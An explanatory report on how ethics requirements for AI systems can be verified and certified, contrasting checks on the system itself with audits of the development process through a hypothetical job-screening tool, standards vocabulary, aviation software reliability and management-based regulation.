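# Verifying System-Level Properties of AI Systems for Ethics Compliance and Certification

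## What is verified, by whom, and for what purpose

Verifying a system-level property means checking whether an AI system itself meets a stated requirement, by test, measurement, inspection or proof. The requirement might be that a chatbot discloses that it is a machine, or that a diagnostic program errs about as often on women as on men. Other ethics requirements concern the people behind the system, such as how carefully they built it, whom they consulted and who is accountable for it. The usual reason for thinking system properties are easier to verify is that an outsider can often check the system without the builders' help.

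Most of these requirements began as general principles. From about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of lists of them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents and counted how many included each principle. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility (which included accountability) in 60 and privacy in 47. Human wellbeing fell under beneficence, the duty to do good, which appeared in 41. Robustness had no heading of its own; the closest topics, safety and security, fell under non-maleficence, the duty not to harm, which appeared in 60. No principle appeared in all 84, and the same word often meant different things in different documents. Under transparency, some called for developers to publish source code, while others called for them to disclose how they use data or what the system's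 limits are.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that people outside an AI developer often lack the evidence to judge whether its conduct matches its stated principles, and that this feeds accusations of "ethics washing". It drew a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind it rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety. It proposed that AI developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument.

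*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an outsider can establish about whether sixteen companies kept eight voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so the scores measure what the public can see rather than what the companies did. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how.

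### Two kinds of requirement

A system property is something true or false of an AI system as it runs or as users encounter it, regardless of who built it or why. One example is whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. Another is whether a car's vision software still recognises a stop sign with graffiti on it. The review article *Trustworthy AI* reports that at least one classifier failed this test.

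A process value is an ethical quality of how people designed, built or ran the system. For example, the developers may have consulted disabled users before settling the design, or obtained consent for the photographs they used as training data. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, lacked that consent. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes the public backlash against the company in 2020, after investigators revealed that it had scraped billions of images from social media. The complaint was about how the company had made the software, which might have matched faces just as well if everyone pictured had agreed.

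The distinction works much better for requirements than for principles. A principle such as fairness is too broad to classify as a whole, because it can involve measures on both the system and the people. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, examined the eight principles of Australia's official AI ethics framework and found measures of both kinds for each one. For fairness, the measures on the system include designing training data and algorithms with fairness in mind and continuously monitoring the results. Those on the people include a procedure for settling trade-offs between rival definitions of fairness, and a board to oversee it. Human wellbeing also involves both kinds, with wellbeing metrics for the system and engagement with the people it affects.

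Much of the literature, including Zhu and colleagues, calls this distinction "product" and "process", but the labels are not standardised. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits from process-oriented ones. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, write of "outcomes" and "process". *AI Integrity* (2026) is the easiest to misread, because it uses "process verification" to mean checking the system's own chain of reasoning. That reasoning is a fact about the system, so this report treats it as a system property.

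Researchers have mostly measured the system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby et al., 2025) collected 791 measures of adherence to ethics principles from 257 articles. About 57% of the measures applied to the model and 43% to its output, with some overlap. About 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest covered seven other principles, including responsibility. The review shows which measures are readily available to assessors, but it is weak evidence of what can be measured because it drew mainly on computing research, which would be expected to focus on software.

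### A running example: a tool that screens job candidates

Suppose a vendor sells employers an AI tool that scores job applications and passes those above a cut-off to a human recruiter. Such tools have gone wrong in practice. *Trustworthy AI* cites corporate recruiting tools that were biased against women. Mökander retells the case of a woman with a competitive CV who could not find work because a vetting system used by many recruiters had added to her file an offence allegedly committed by someone with the same name and postcode.

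Five ethics requirements for the tool will serve as examples. The first three are about the tool itself, and the last two are about how the vendor made and runs it.

1. Disclosure: before candidates submit an application, the tool displays a notice that an AI system will score it.
2. Even error rates: among candidates who are qualified for the job, the share whom the tool wrongly places below the cut-off does not differ much between women and men, or between ethnic groups.
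3. Robustness: a candidate's score stays nearly the same when the CV changes in ways that have no bearing on the job, such as layout or file format, and hidden text inserted to game the tool does not raise it.
4. Consultation: before settling the design, the vendor consulted people whom the tool would affect, including candidates from groups that employers have often discriminated against, and took their answers into account.
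5. Answerability: a named person at the vendor answers for the tool's results and has the authority to correct or withdraw it.

These five are simplified, but they are close to what writers of certification criteria ask for. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) says people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and developers should involve everyone potentially affected, including vulnerable groups, in design decisions. It lists accountability among its four overarching principles and has chapters on fairness and robustness. The wording of the five is still loose. "Much" and "nearly" have no number attached, and "took into account" could cover almost anything.

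### Verification, conformity assessment, audit and certification

These four words have overlapping meanings in ordinary use, which a vendor can exploit. A vendor that says the screening tool was "audited" might mean that a laboratory measured the tool's error rates or that a consultant read the vendor's policies.

Verification means checking whether a system meets a requirement. For example, an assessor can verify the second requirement by running a few thousand test applications through the tool and comparing the error rates for women and men. Computer scientists often use the word more strictly, for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. Brundage and colleagues point out that most claims about AI will never be that certain, but that evidence can still show them to be likely or unlikely.

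ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary shared by the two main international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements. Someone states the requirements, and an assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. A reviewer then considers whether the evidence is adequate, and a decision follows. If the decision is favourable, the responsible body issues a statement of conformity. It may later repeat some of the checks to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance. The procedure can also show that the object does not meet the requirements.

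In the same vocabulary, an audit is a way of getting the evidence, in which the auditor obtains relevant information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. The auditor may examine a product, a service, a process or an organisation's management system. Outside the standards world, people use the word more loosely. Social scientists, for example, call a certain kind of field experiment an audit study. In the best-known one, as Mökander describes it, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were similar except for the name. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. The same method would work on the screening tool, and would require nothing from the vendor except the chance to submit applications. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for a retrospective look at outcomes, and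 "assurance" for work that also covers the process and continues throughout development. Because usage varies, anyone told that an AI system has passed an audit needs to know what the auditor examined and against which requirements.

Certification is the last step. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. It turns someone's findings into a formal statement that others can rely on, without adding new facts about the tool, and it covers only what the criteria cover. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord. Meeting that standard does not establish that the pot is safe, because the standard leaves out the heating element. A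 candidate would learn equally little about the screening tool's error rates from a certificate for its disclosure notice.

### Who takes part

Cihon and colleagues name four roles. The applicant controls what is being certified and requests the certificate. In the example, the applicant is the vendor, so job seekers are better called candidates. The assessor examines whether the tool meets the criteria. The certifier issues the certificate and may also be the assessor. If they are separate, a public agency might certify a tool based on a private laboratory's tests. The audience is whoever uses the information from the certification.

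An assessment of the screening tool has a mixed audience. Employers want to know whether to buy the tool, regulators whether it is lawful, and candidates whether it will treat them fairly, although candidates have no say in the purchase. The vendor may pay for an assessment to find faults while they are cheap to fix and to reassure customers. Mökander notes a tension between the aims of different auditors. Commercial auditors largely work to provide reassurance, as the accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s about financial audits, whereas researchers who run audit studies have often set out to expose injustice. Competent assessors with these aims may well choose different tests.

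ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of assessment by who carries them out. The provider of the object carries out a first-party assessment, usually called self-assessment. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as an employer that tests the screening tool before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company could qualify.

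Cihon and colleagues use the term "self-certification" when the applicant is also the certifier, whereas ISO/IEC call this a declaration and reserve "certification" for third parties. The ISO/IEC usage is safer because a reader who sees "certified" is likely to assume that somebody independent was involved.

The advantage of self-assessment is that the vendor already has the data, the code and the staff who understand them, but the vendor also has an obvious conflict of interest. Carnahan and Phelps write that suppliers' declarations are generally suitable where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter false statements, or where bad products can be taken off the market. The screening tool fits these conditions badly. A candidate whom it wrongly rejects loses a chance of a job and usually cannot know that the tool was at fault, so complaints will not reliably reveal errors. This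 is a fair argument for an outside assessor. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) holds that no scheme is credible unless those who build systems are clearly separate from those who evaluate them.

Independence is a matter of degree, however. Mökander reports the objection that audits commissioned by technology providers are not independent enough, because the provider chooses and pays the auditor. An independent auditor may also lack skill. Accreditation partly addresses these problems by having another body attest that an assessor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

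### What a certificate can be about

A certificate can attach to a product, a process, a person or an organisation, and the choice decides what it is evidence of.

| Object | In the example | What the certificate would tell an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The screening tool, in a stated version | The tool met stated criteria, such as even error rates, when the assessor examined it |
| Process | The vendor's procedure for developing and testing the tool | The vendor followed stated steps, such as consulting candidates |
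| Person | An engineer on the vendor's staff | The engineer has shown certain knowledge or skills |
| Organisation | The vendor as a company | The vendor has certain policies, responsibilities and controls in place |

The requirements on disclosure, error rates and robustness call for a certificate for the product, while those on consultation and answerability call for one for the process or the organisation. A certificate for a person is the least directly related to all five, since a well-trained engineer can still work on a bad tool. Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven programmes and proposals in 2021 and rated this type low on accuracy, because the knowledge it certifies dates quickly, and on how far it advances its purpose.

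Process and organisation are harder to distinguish, because many company certificates are based on management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, which set out how an organisation should run its procedures. An assessor who certifies the vendor against such a standard has examined its documented policies and whether staff follow them. The assessor may not have put any applications through the screening tool, so the certificate does not show an employer that the tool's error rates are equal.

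## Deciding whether a requirement can be checked on the system or only in the process behind it

An assessor has to decide where to look for evidence on each of the five requirements for the screening tool. Looking for evidence of even error rates, for example, can be very different from looking for evidence of consultation.

To measure the error rates, the assessor needs test applications from people whose qualifications are already known. Suppose the tool puts 20% of 2,000 qualified men and 25% of 2,000 qualified women below the cut-off. The gap is five percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance is a poor explanation. A second assessor can run the same applications through the same version of the tool and should get nearly the same counts. If the vendor objects, both sides can examine the point in dispute, such as whether the applications resembled real ones,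 without relying on the vendor's opinion of its own tool.

The consultation took place months or years ago, and the assessor cannot run it again. The assessor has only the invitations, minutes and summaries, mostly written by the vendor's staff. The requirement is that the vendor took people's answers into account, which depends on whether the designers listened with some willingness to change the design. Even complete minutes cannot establish this, because a team that had already settled everything could have held the same meetings and written the same minutes.

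System properties seem easier to verify because an outsider can observe them on the tool itself, repeat the test and often express the result as a number, without relying on the vendor's word. But the outsider can repeat the test only if the vendor keeps the tested version available, and many vendors update their software every few weeks. The number is only as reliable as the judgement of who was qualified, so if past recruiters made that judgement, the benchmark includes their prejudices. And if the vendor supplies the test copy, the outsider has to trust that employers receive the same one, because the test cannot show this.

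Process evidence can also be better than the consultation example suggests. An assessor can watch a complaints desk at work, or interview the people who attended the meetings. Motives make processes hard to judge, and software raises a similar problem. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as it did. A car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit or because it is avoiding a crash, and the second may not be a fault at all. But an assessor with enough access can rerun the car's software to look for the reason, and cannot do the same with what a designer was thinking two years ago.

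### Credence attributes and Potemkin attributes

Cihon and colleagues make a related distinction, which they take from research on quality labels. Outsiders can establish a *credence attribute* only through repeated observation or at great cost. Examples include explainability across a wide range of uses, and bias. A rejected candidate cannot tell from one rejection whether a hiring tool is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of decisions can. Outsiders cannot establish a *Potemkin attribute* without inside information. Examples include whether developers followed ethical or labour standards and how thoroughly they tested a system before release.

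System properties are easier to verify than the process behind them for an organised outsider with time, data and some access to the system. A single candidate would find the tool's error rates about as hard to check as what happened in the vendor's meetings.

The distinction works less well for sorting whole topics. Cihon and colleagues list safety and security against rare or diverse threats as credence attributes in their text, but list a system's security as a Potemkin attribute in their summary table. Both classifications are reasonable because security covers several questions. An outsider can attack the screening tool repeatedly and report how often the attacks work, but only an insider can show who holds the passwords to the server. The category therefore depends on the exact question and on how much access the assessor has.

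The reason for asking about the process also matters. Whether the vendor tested the tool on reformatted CVs before release is a Potemkin attribute, but an assessor who can run that test today loses little by not knowing, because the vendor's testing mattered mainly as a sign of how the tool would behave. Consultation is different if the affected people were owed a say, because a tool with excellent error rates would still fail the requirement if nobody had asked them.

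### Measures on the product and on the process

Zhu and colleagues approach the question from the builder's perspective, in a table of product and process measures for Australia's eight principles. Selected rows appear below in shortened form.

| Principle | Measures on the product | Measures on the process and people |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | Designs that keep data where it was collected, privacy-protecting algorithms, monitoring | A procedure for trading privacy off against accuracy or profit |
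| Transparency and explainability | Explanations suited to different readers, records of where data and models came from, a "why did you do that" button | Open development, with access for affected people or their representatives |
| Contestability | Features that let a person intervene before or after a decision | A definition of what people can contest, with assigned roles |
| Accountability | Features that trace each decision to an accountable person or body | Procedures for managing data and other components throughout their life |

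Zhu and colleagues treat the first five principles, from human wellbeing to reliability and safety, as similar to software qualities. They class transparency, contestability and accountability as governance issues, but describe all three as clear requirements for functions that either the software or the organisation behind it must provide. Transparency is a governance issue in the sense that it helps people oversee the system, which has little bearing on how hard it is to check. An assessor can check much of it on the system itself. For example, anyone who opens the application page can see whether the screening tool displays its notice.

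In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) advise relying more on process measures where a principle is hard to define and quantify, and more on product measures where developers can define, quantify and technically assure it. Human-centred values, for example, may be hard to validate with numbers. They also recommend that every ethical requirement have acceptance criteria, so that a person or machine can later check it, and that developers revise or remove any requirement that nobody can check.

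Revising a requirement that cannot be measured is usually better than deleting it, because it may still be verifiable, at least in part. A team that deleted every such requirement would be left with a specification of error rates and response times. Consultation requirements would be among the first deleted, although an assessor can check a good deal about consultation without numbers, such as whether the people consulted saw the design while it could still be changed.

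### The objection that procedures are easy to audit

People who have worked with management-system standards may find process requirements easier to check than properties of the system itself. An auditor can establish in a few days whether a company has a policy, whether staff have been trained and whether the log is complete. These checks need no test data and no agreed definition of a qualified job candidate, and the same method works at other companies. This helps explain why such standards have spread so widely and why AI now has its own, ISO/IEC 42001, along with EN 18286 on quality management under the EU's AI Act.

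Cihon and colleagues give this objection some support. They rate certificates for individuals low on accuracy, but third-party certification of organisations high, because it can use established auditing methods. They rate third-party certification of AI systems "high" in their table but "medium" in their explanation. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they do not show that certificates for systems are more accurate than those for organisations.

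The auditor can, however, easily confirm that a procedure exists and that staff have completed its steps. Suppose the vendor's rules require a consultation before the design is final. The auditor finds the invitations, the minutes and a signature, and correctly reports that the vendor followed its rules. These records would be the same even if the designers had ignored every answer. Cihon and colleagues call such purely formal compliance symbolic adoption, and report that companies sometimes mix it with substantive adoption within the same certification programme.

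Requiring a vendor to have and follow a consultation procedure is therefore different from requiring it to take the answers into account. The first requirement is easier to verify because it is weaker. If an assessor substitutes it for the second, the certificate may be accurate and still miss the purpose of the requirement. Cihon and colleagues call this *means-ends decoupling*, in which a programme enforces its criteria properly but does not bring about the intended change.

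The same substitution can happen with system properties. A disclosure notice in tiny grey type would pass a careless test of whether the tool displays one. But the assessor can improve that test, for example by showing the page to a hundred people and asking them afterwards who or what will score their application. Devising an equivalent test of whether designers listened is much harder. Cihon and colleagues recommend that assessors gather their own evidence rather than rely on the applicant's documents, and that they assess continuously. Both steps would make symbolic adoption harder, but they would also use up much of the time that auditing the procedure was supposed to save.

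### The objection that no specification is complete

A test can only check what somebody thought to specify. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is more than a practical difficulty for AI, because developers use AI to solve problems without detailed instructions and so cannot write down every goal, side effect and ethical constraint in full. A screening tool could pass tests for gender and ethnic bias and still mark down people who took time off to care for a relative, because nobody thought to test for that group. On this view, an assessor also needs evidence of careful development, since careful developers are more likely to notice what the tests omit.

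The objection is right about the tests, but process evidence covers unforeseen hazards only indirectly. A list of hazards, like a test suite, includes only what its writers imagined. Careful developers can search more widely, by having more kinds of people look for problems, and can routinely revise the specification when they find one. An assessor can examine how widely they searched, but cannot infer from this that they missed nothing.

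Records of the process are more useful for exposing gaps. Zhu and colleagues retrospectively reviewed a project that predicted crop yields from satellite images and farm data. The team had considered how someone might misuse the data, but not the predictive models. It had examined fairness in the data and the models, but had not explained these issues to the farmers who supplied the data. A test of the model's accuracy would have revealed neither omission. Because the organisation that ran the project also reviewed it, this record may be more candid than those an assessor can expect to receive.

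Zhu and colleagues also emphasize monitoring after release, because no measure taken beforehand guarantees a good result. Monitoring involves both process and product, since the monitoring procedure is part of the vendor's process and its results are evidence about the tool. If complaints from returning carers accumulate, the vendor or a regulator can turn them into a new requirement and test the tool against it on thousands of applications. Many unforeseen problems can in this way become properties that can be checked on the system.

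### The objection from aviation software

Aviation is a harder case because the requirement is clear, but testing still cannot show that software meets it. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The official figure excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that exempting software is unreasonable where engineers otherwise quantify risk. The requirement is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

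Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing a similar requirement would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
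|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.14 million years |
| 10 | about 114,000 years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | about 114 years |

Even this is optimistic, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Finding and fixing faults along the way does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took published data on six programs and assumed each would keep improving at the same pace. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

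Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester may believe after a run without failures. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and who has seen the system work for *t*₀ hours, the probability that it will work for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only a 50% chance of another thousand. The chance of a further billion hours without failure would be about one in a million.

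DO-178, the avionics software standard of the time, therefore set no numerical failure rate for software. It gave guidelines for good development and documentation practice, which is process assurance. If aircraft software depends on process evidence, preferring tests for a chatbot may seem odd.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the guidelines on good practice "fall far short of providing the assurance needed". They considered a development method that had produced *n* products, all of which met their reliability target. Someone with no prior opinion of the method should put the probability that the next product meets its target at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has established that the first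 ten succeeded. Combining a good process with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

Some complex software has nevertheless proved extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Good development practices may well explain much of that reliability, but people learned of it from the service record of many copies, which is evidence about the system. Their later paper, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, still listed more rigorous use of process evidence among the field's research needs.

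The aviation argument therefore shows that testing before release cannot establish some system properties, but not that a process audit can. One alternative is to rely less on the software. Draft British guidance for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower risk have to add separate safety mechanisms.

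Most ethics requirements are also far less demanding than one failure in a billion hours. The screening tool's five-point gap showed up clearly with 4,000 applications, and 3,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of roughly one failure in a thousand. It also helps if tests can run faster than the system is normally used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day but testers can run ten a second, they could check the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 16 months. They warned that judging whether each answer is correct may take much longer than producing it, as it certainly would for job applications.

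The objection still holds for rare and serious failures, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm in one conversation in ten million. It also holds when someone is deliberately looking for weaknesses in the system. Reliability estimates assume that the test inputs resemble those in actual use, but a job candidate who hides text in a CV will choose whatever input the testers missed. In these cases, evidence of how widely the vendor searched for failures is useful, provided that nobody presents it as a measured failure rate.

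### The objection from management-based regulation

Regulators have sometimes chosen process rules when they could have written rules about results. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three kinds of rule. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, and performance-based rules prescribe results. Management-based rules require a company to make and follow its own plan for reaching a public goal. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules work well where companies differ greatly and their results are relatively hard to monitor.

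Food safety is one of their main examples. American meat inspectors had long relied on sight and smell, which are poor ways to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where it can control them and set a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must then monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records.

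Regulators may turn to process rules when results are costly to measure, but that does not mean processes are easier to verify. In the case of meat, inspectors still check results. They may take samples and make their own measurements, and a plant that ships contaminated food breaks the rules however good its plan is. Many of the plan's own limits are also measurements. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as good management, which makes it harder for an assessor to verify. They argue for management-based rules partly because companies know more than regulators about their own risks and how to control them. That is a good reason to let companies plan, but it does not help an assessor tell a sincere plan from a token one.

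Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider AI too varied and too quick to change for uniform design standards or performance tests, and favour rules that require companies to manage their risks under constant human oversight. They make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks such as braking, where it would be reasonable to expect an AI-assisted system to pass the same test as any other brakes. Performance tests are harder to apply to general-purpose models because those models have so many uses.

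The screening tool, like the brakes, can be tested directly. This would be true even if the vendor had built it on a general-purpose language model, because an assessor can test how the tool ranks applications without testing everything else the model can do. The difficulty that Coglianese and Crum describe mainly affects anyone who has to assess the underlying model for all its uses.

One of their own examples also supports testing results. A rule that forbids developers to use race as an input may fail to prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from postcodes and other inputs that correlate with race. An assessor could find this by comparing error rates between ethnic groups, but would miss it by inspecting only the list of inputs.

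### Do certified processes go with better outcomes?

Process certificates would be much more valuable to an assessor if they reliably predicted how products behave. The best evidence comes from older management-system standards. Cihon and colleagues summarise studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, that found significant correlations between certification and having environmental management practices in place, and between those practices and better environmental performance. They report similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series on quality management.

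This is evidence that certification is often more than paperwork. It is weaker evidence that a certificate predicts results. A positive correlation between having a certificate and performing well is the natural guess, but two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If each were 0.5, the third could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

The correlations also don't show that certification caused the improvement. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies with higher revenues adopted standards more substantively because they could afford to. Such companies might have performed better even without a certificate. As late as 2006, Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* found relatively few empirical studies of management-based approaches and surprisingly little effort to synthesise them.

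The evidence that process certificates predict results is even weaker for AI, because the studies concern pollution and manufacturing quality, and ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from 2023. Researchers could test whether certified AI vendors have tools with smaller gaps in error rates, but they would have to measure the tools to do it, so a certificate's credibility as a predictor depends on system tests. Until such studies exist, an employer can reasonably treat a certificate as a modest point in a vendor's favour, but should still ask for the error rates.

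### Sorting the five requirements

These arguments suggest a procedure that an assessor can apply to each requirement before planning any tests.

1. Imagine that another company, with different motives and habits, had produced and presented an identical tool. If the tool would meet or fail the requirement just as before, the requirement concerns a system property. If the answer could change, it concerns the process.
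2. For a system property, estimate how many observations would settle the matter and whether an outsider could make them.
3. If no feasible number would be enough, reduce the claim to what tests can support, or add safeguards so that less depends on the tool. Use process evidence as support, and label it as such.
4. For a process requirement, ask why people want it. If they want it only because it makes the tool behave better, test the behaviour wherever possible. If they want it for its own sake, no test of the tool can replace it.
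5. Separate out any part of a process requirement that an outsider can observe today. For the rest, look for evidence from people other than the vendor.

Applied to the screening tool, the procedure gives the following results.

| Requirement | Kind | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | System property | A look at every page or app through which candidates apply | Whether candidates notice and understand the notice |
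| Even error rates | System property | Scores for several thousand applications from people with known qualifications | Whether the judgement of who was qualified was itself fair |
| Robustness | System property | Pairs of CVs that differ only in layout, format or hidden text | Tricks that the testers did not think of |
| Consultation | Process value | Interviews with the people consulted, and versions of the design from before and after | Whether the designers gave the answers serious thought |
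| Answerability | Process value | The person's written authority, and the handling of a test complaint | Whether the person could act against the vendor's commercial interest |

The three system properties take very different amounts of work to check. The assessor can check disclosure in an afternoon. Measuring error rates takes thousands of applications, and the rates for small groups are imprecise. With only 100 qualified candidates from one ethnic group, the standard error on a 20% rejection rate is four percentage points, so the assessor could easily miss a five-point gap. Testing robustness to layout only requires running enough pairs. Hidden text calls for the third step, because however many tricks fail, another might still work. The assessor can report which tricks failed and what the vendor did to look for others.

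Consultation is a process value under the first step, because a vendor that consulted nobody could have built an identical tool. People want consultation partly because it improves the design, and the assessor can test some of those improvements directly. They also want it because candidates have a stake in how employers judge them, and the assessor needs the candidates' own accounts to check whether the vendor listened to them. If several candidates remember raising the same problem, and the next version of the design dealt with it, that is fairly strong evidence that the vendor did. If the design did not change, the vendor may have had good reasons, and the assessor should ask for a record of them made at the time.

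Answerability is easier to split into a part that can be checked on the system and a part that can be checked only in the company behind it. In the crop-yield project, Zhu and colleagues had not assigned accountability to any particular role, but their records of data, code and model versions allowed someone to trace what had happened. This traceability is a system property, which an assessor can check by picking a past decision and asking for the version of the tool that made it. The authority of the person named as accountable is a fact about the company. A letter of appointment is weak evidence of that authority, and an occasion when the person withdrew a faulty version despite the sales department's objections would be much better evidence.

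## Turning a value into a requirement that can be tested

Someone has to decide how large a gap in error rates is acceptable before an assessor can pass or fail the screening tool on it. A requirement becomes a specification when it is worded precisely enough for a test or proof to show whether the tool meets it.

Getting there from a value takes several steps. A value, such as fairness, is something worth having. A norm says how people or systems ought to act because of it, and a requirement applies the norm to a particular system. An indicator is the quantity or question that an assessor uses to check the requirement, and a threshold is the level at which the requirement counts as met. Two of the tool's requirements might develop like this:

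| Step | Disclosure | Even error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Transparency | Fairness |
| Norm | People should know when a machine is judging them | Qualified people should have the same chance, whatever their sex or ethnicity |
| Requirement | The application page displays a notice before the candidate submits | The tool rejects similar shares of the qualified candidates in each group |
| Indicator | Share of test readers who can say afterwards that an AI system will score the application | Gap between the highest and lowest rejection rates |
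| Threshold | At least 90 in 100 | At most 3 percentage points |

These thresholds are only illustrations. Someone else could argue for 95 readers or two points, and the idea of fairness or transparency alone would not settle the argument. Each step also leaves something out. For example, a norm based on fairness could instead have addressed people who never had the chance to become qualified, and a tool that meets the requirement in the right-hand column may not help them.

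A usable specification must also define which cases the threshold covers. The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) bases its audit catalogue on a statistical definition of where a system will be used, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and tests on independently sampled data. For the screening tool, this would mean naming the jobs and kinds of candidate, setting a stricter limit where a wrong rejection does more harm, and testing on a fresh sample of applications.

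*The Ethical Requirements Stack* (Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson, 2026) applies a common software practice, breaking large goals into small tasks, to ethics. In two workshops, ten researchers worked on an imaginary fitness-tracking app. They started with the theme of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. From this they derived the goal that users can withdraw consent at any time, then consent screens with permission controls, and finally a task that lets users view, change or delete their data. An assessor can check this task by deleting some data and looking for what remains. But because the theme was legal compliance rather than privacy itself, the later steps could easily miss any part of privacy that the law leaves out. ChatGPT wrote 620 of the workshops' 869 requirements. Long lists of possible requirements are now easy to produce, but someone still has to judge which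 ones express the value.

### The Glass-Box method

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to make each step from value to requirement explicit so that others can dispute it. The method is for systems whose inner workings an assessor cannot see or understand. The assessor sets limits on the system's inputs and outputs, called the "glass box", and checks whether they stay within those limits.

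In the interpretation stage, the people responsible for the system discuss its values with stakeholders and write statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, in a mortgage application, giving the bank only the information that the tax agency already holds counts as respecting the customer's privacy. The context matters because few people would think that giving an employer all their tax information respects their privacy. Developers then turn the norm into a requirement that the system receives the tax agency's information and no other input. They also record which norm each requirement serves, so that a reader can trace any check back to a value.

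In the observation stage, an assessor uses formal proof, simulation or monitoring to check only the requirements on inputs and outputs. The same checks therefore work on both a neural network and a set of hand-written rules. An assessor can also check one system against competing interpretations of a value.

The mortgage example shows how much there is to interpret. Aler Tubella and colleagues identify three kinds of fairness in a bank's lending and suggest norms for them:

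- Between the bank and the customer, the bank should grant a loan that is below 70% of what the property would fetch in a forced sale, because it could recover its money. It should also grant a loan whose monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income, because the customer can afford it.
- Between customers, two people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000.
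- Over time, the bank should not change its policy drastically without warning.

They do not defend these particular numbers, but writing them down lets a critic see exactly what to object to. A critic might, for example, object to the period over which the bank considers income. If the bank looks ten years ahead instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs over those on temporary contracts.

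Precise norms also make conflicts easier to find. If the bank grants every loan below the 30% limit and refuses every loan above it, two customers whose incomes differ by $10 may fall on opposite sides of the limit, even though the norm for similar customers requires the same decision for both. If the bank also approves the customer with the lower income, the same problem arises with the customer whose income is next lowest. A bank with many customers could fully follow both norms only by approving almost everyone.

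Fairness can also conflict with privacy. A couple expecting a child may plan to work part-time, which would reduce their income by 25%. Payments that now take 30% of their income would then take 40%. The bank has a fair reason to want to know this, but the privacy norm allows the couple not to mention it.

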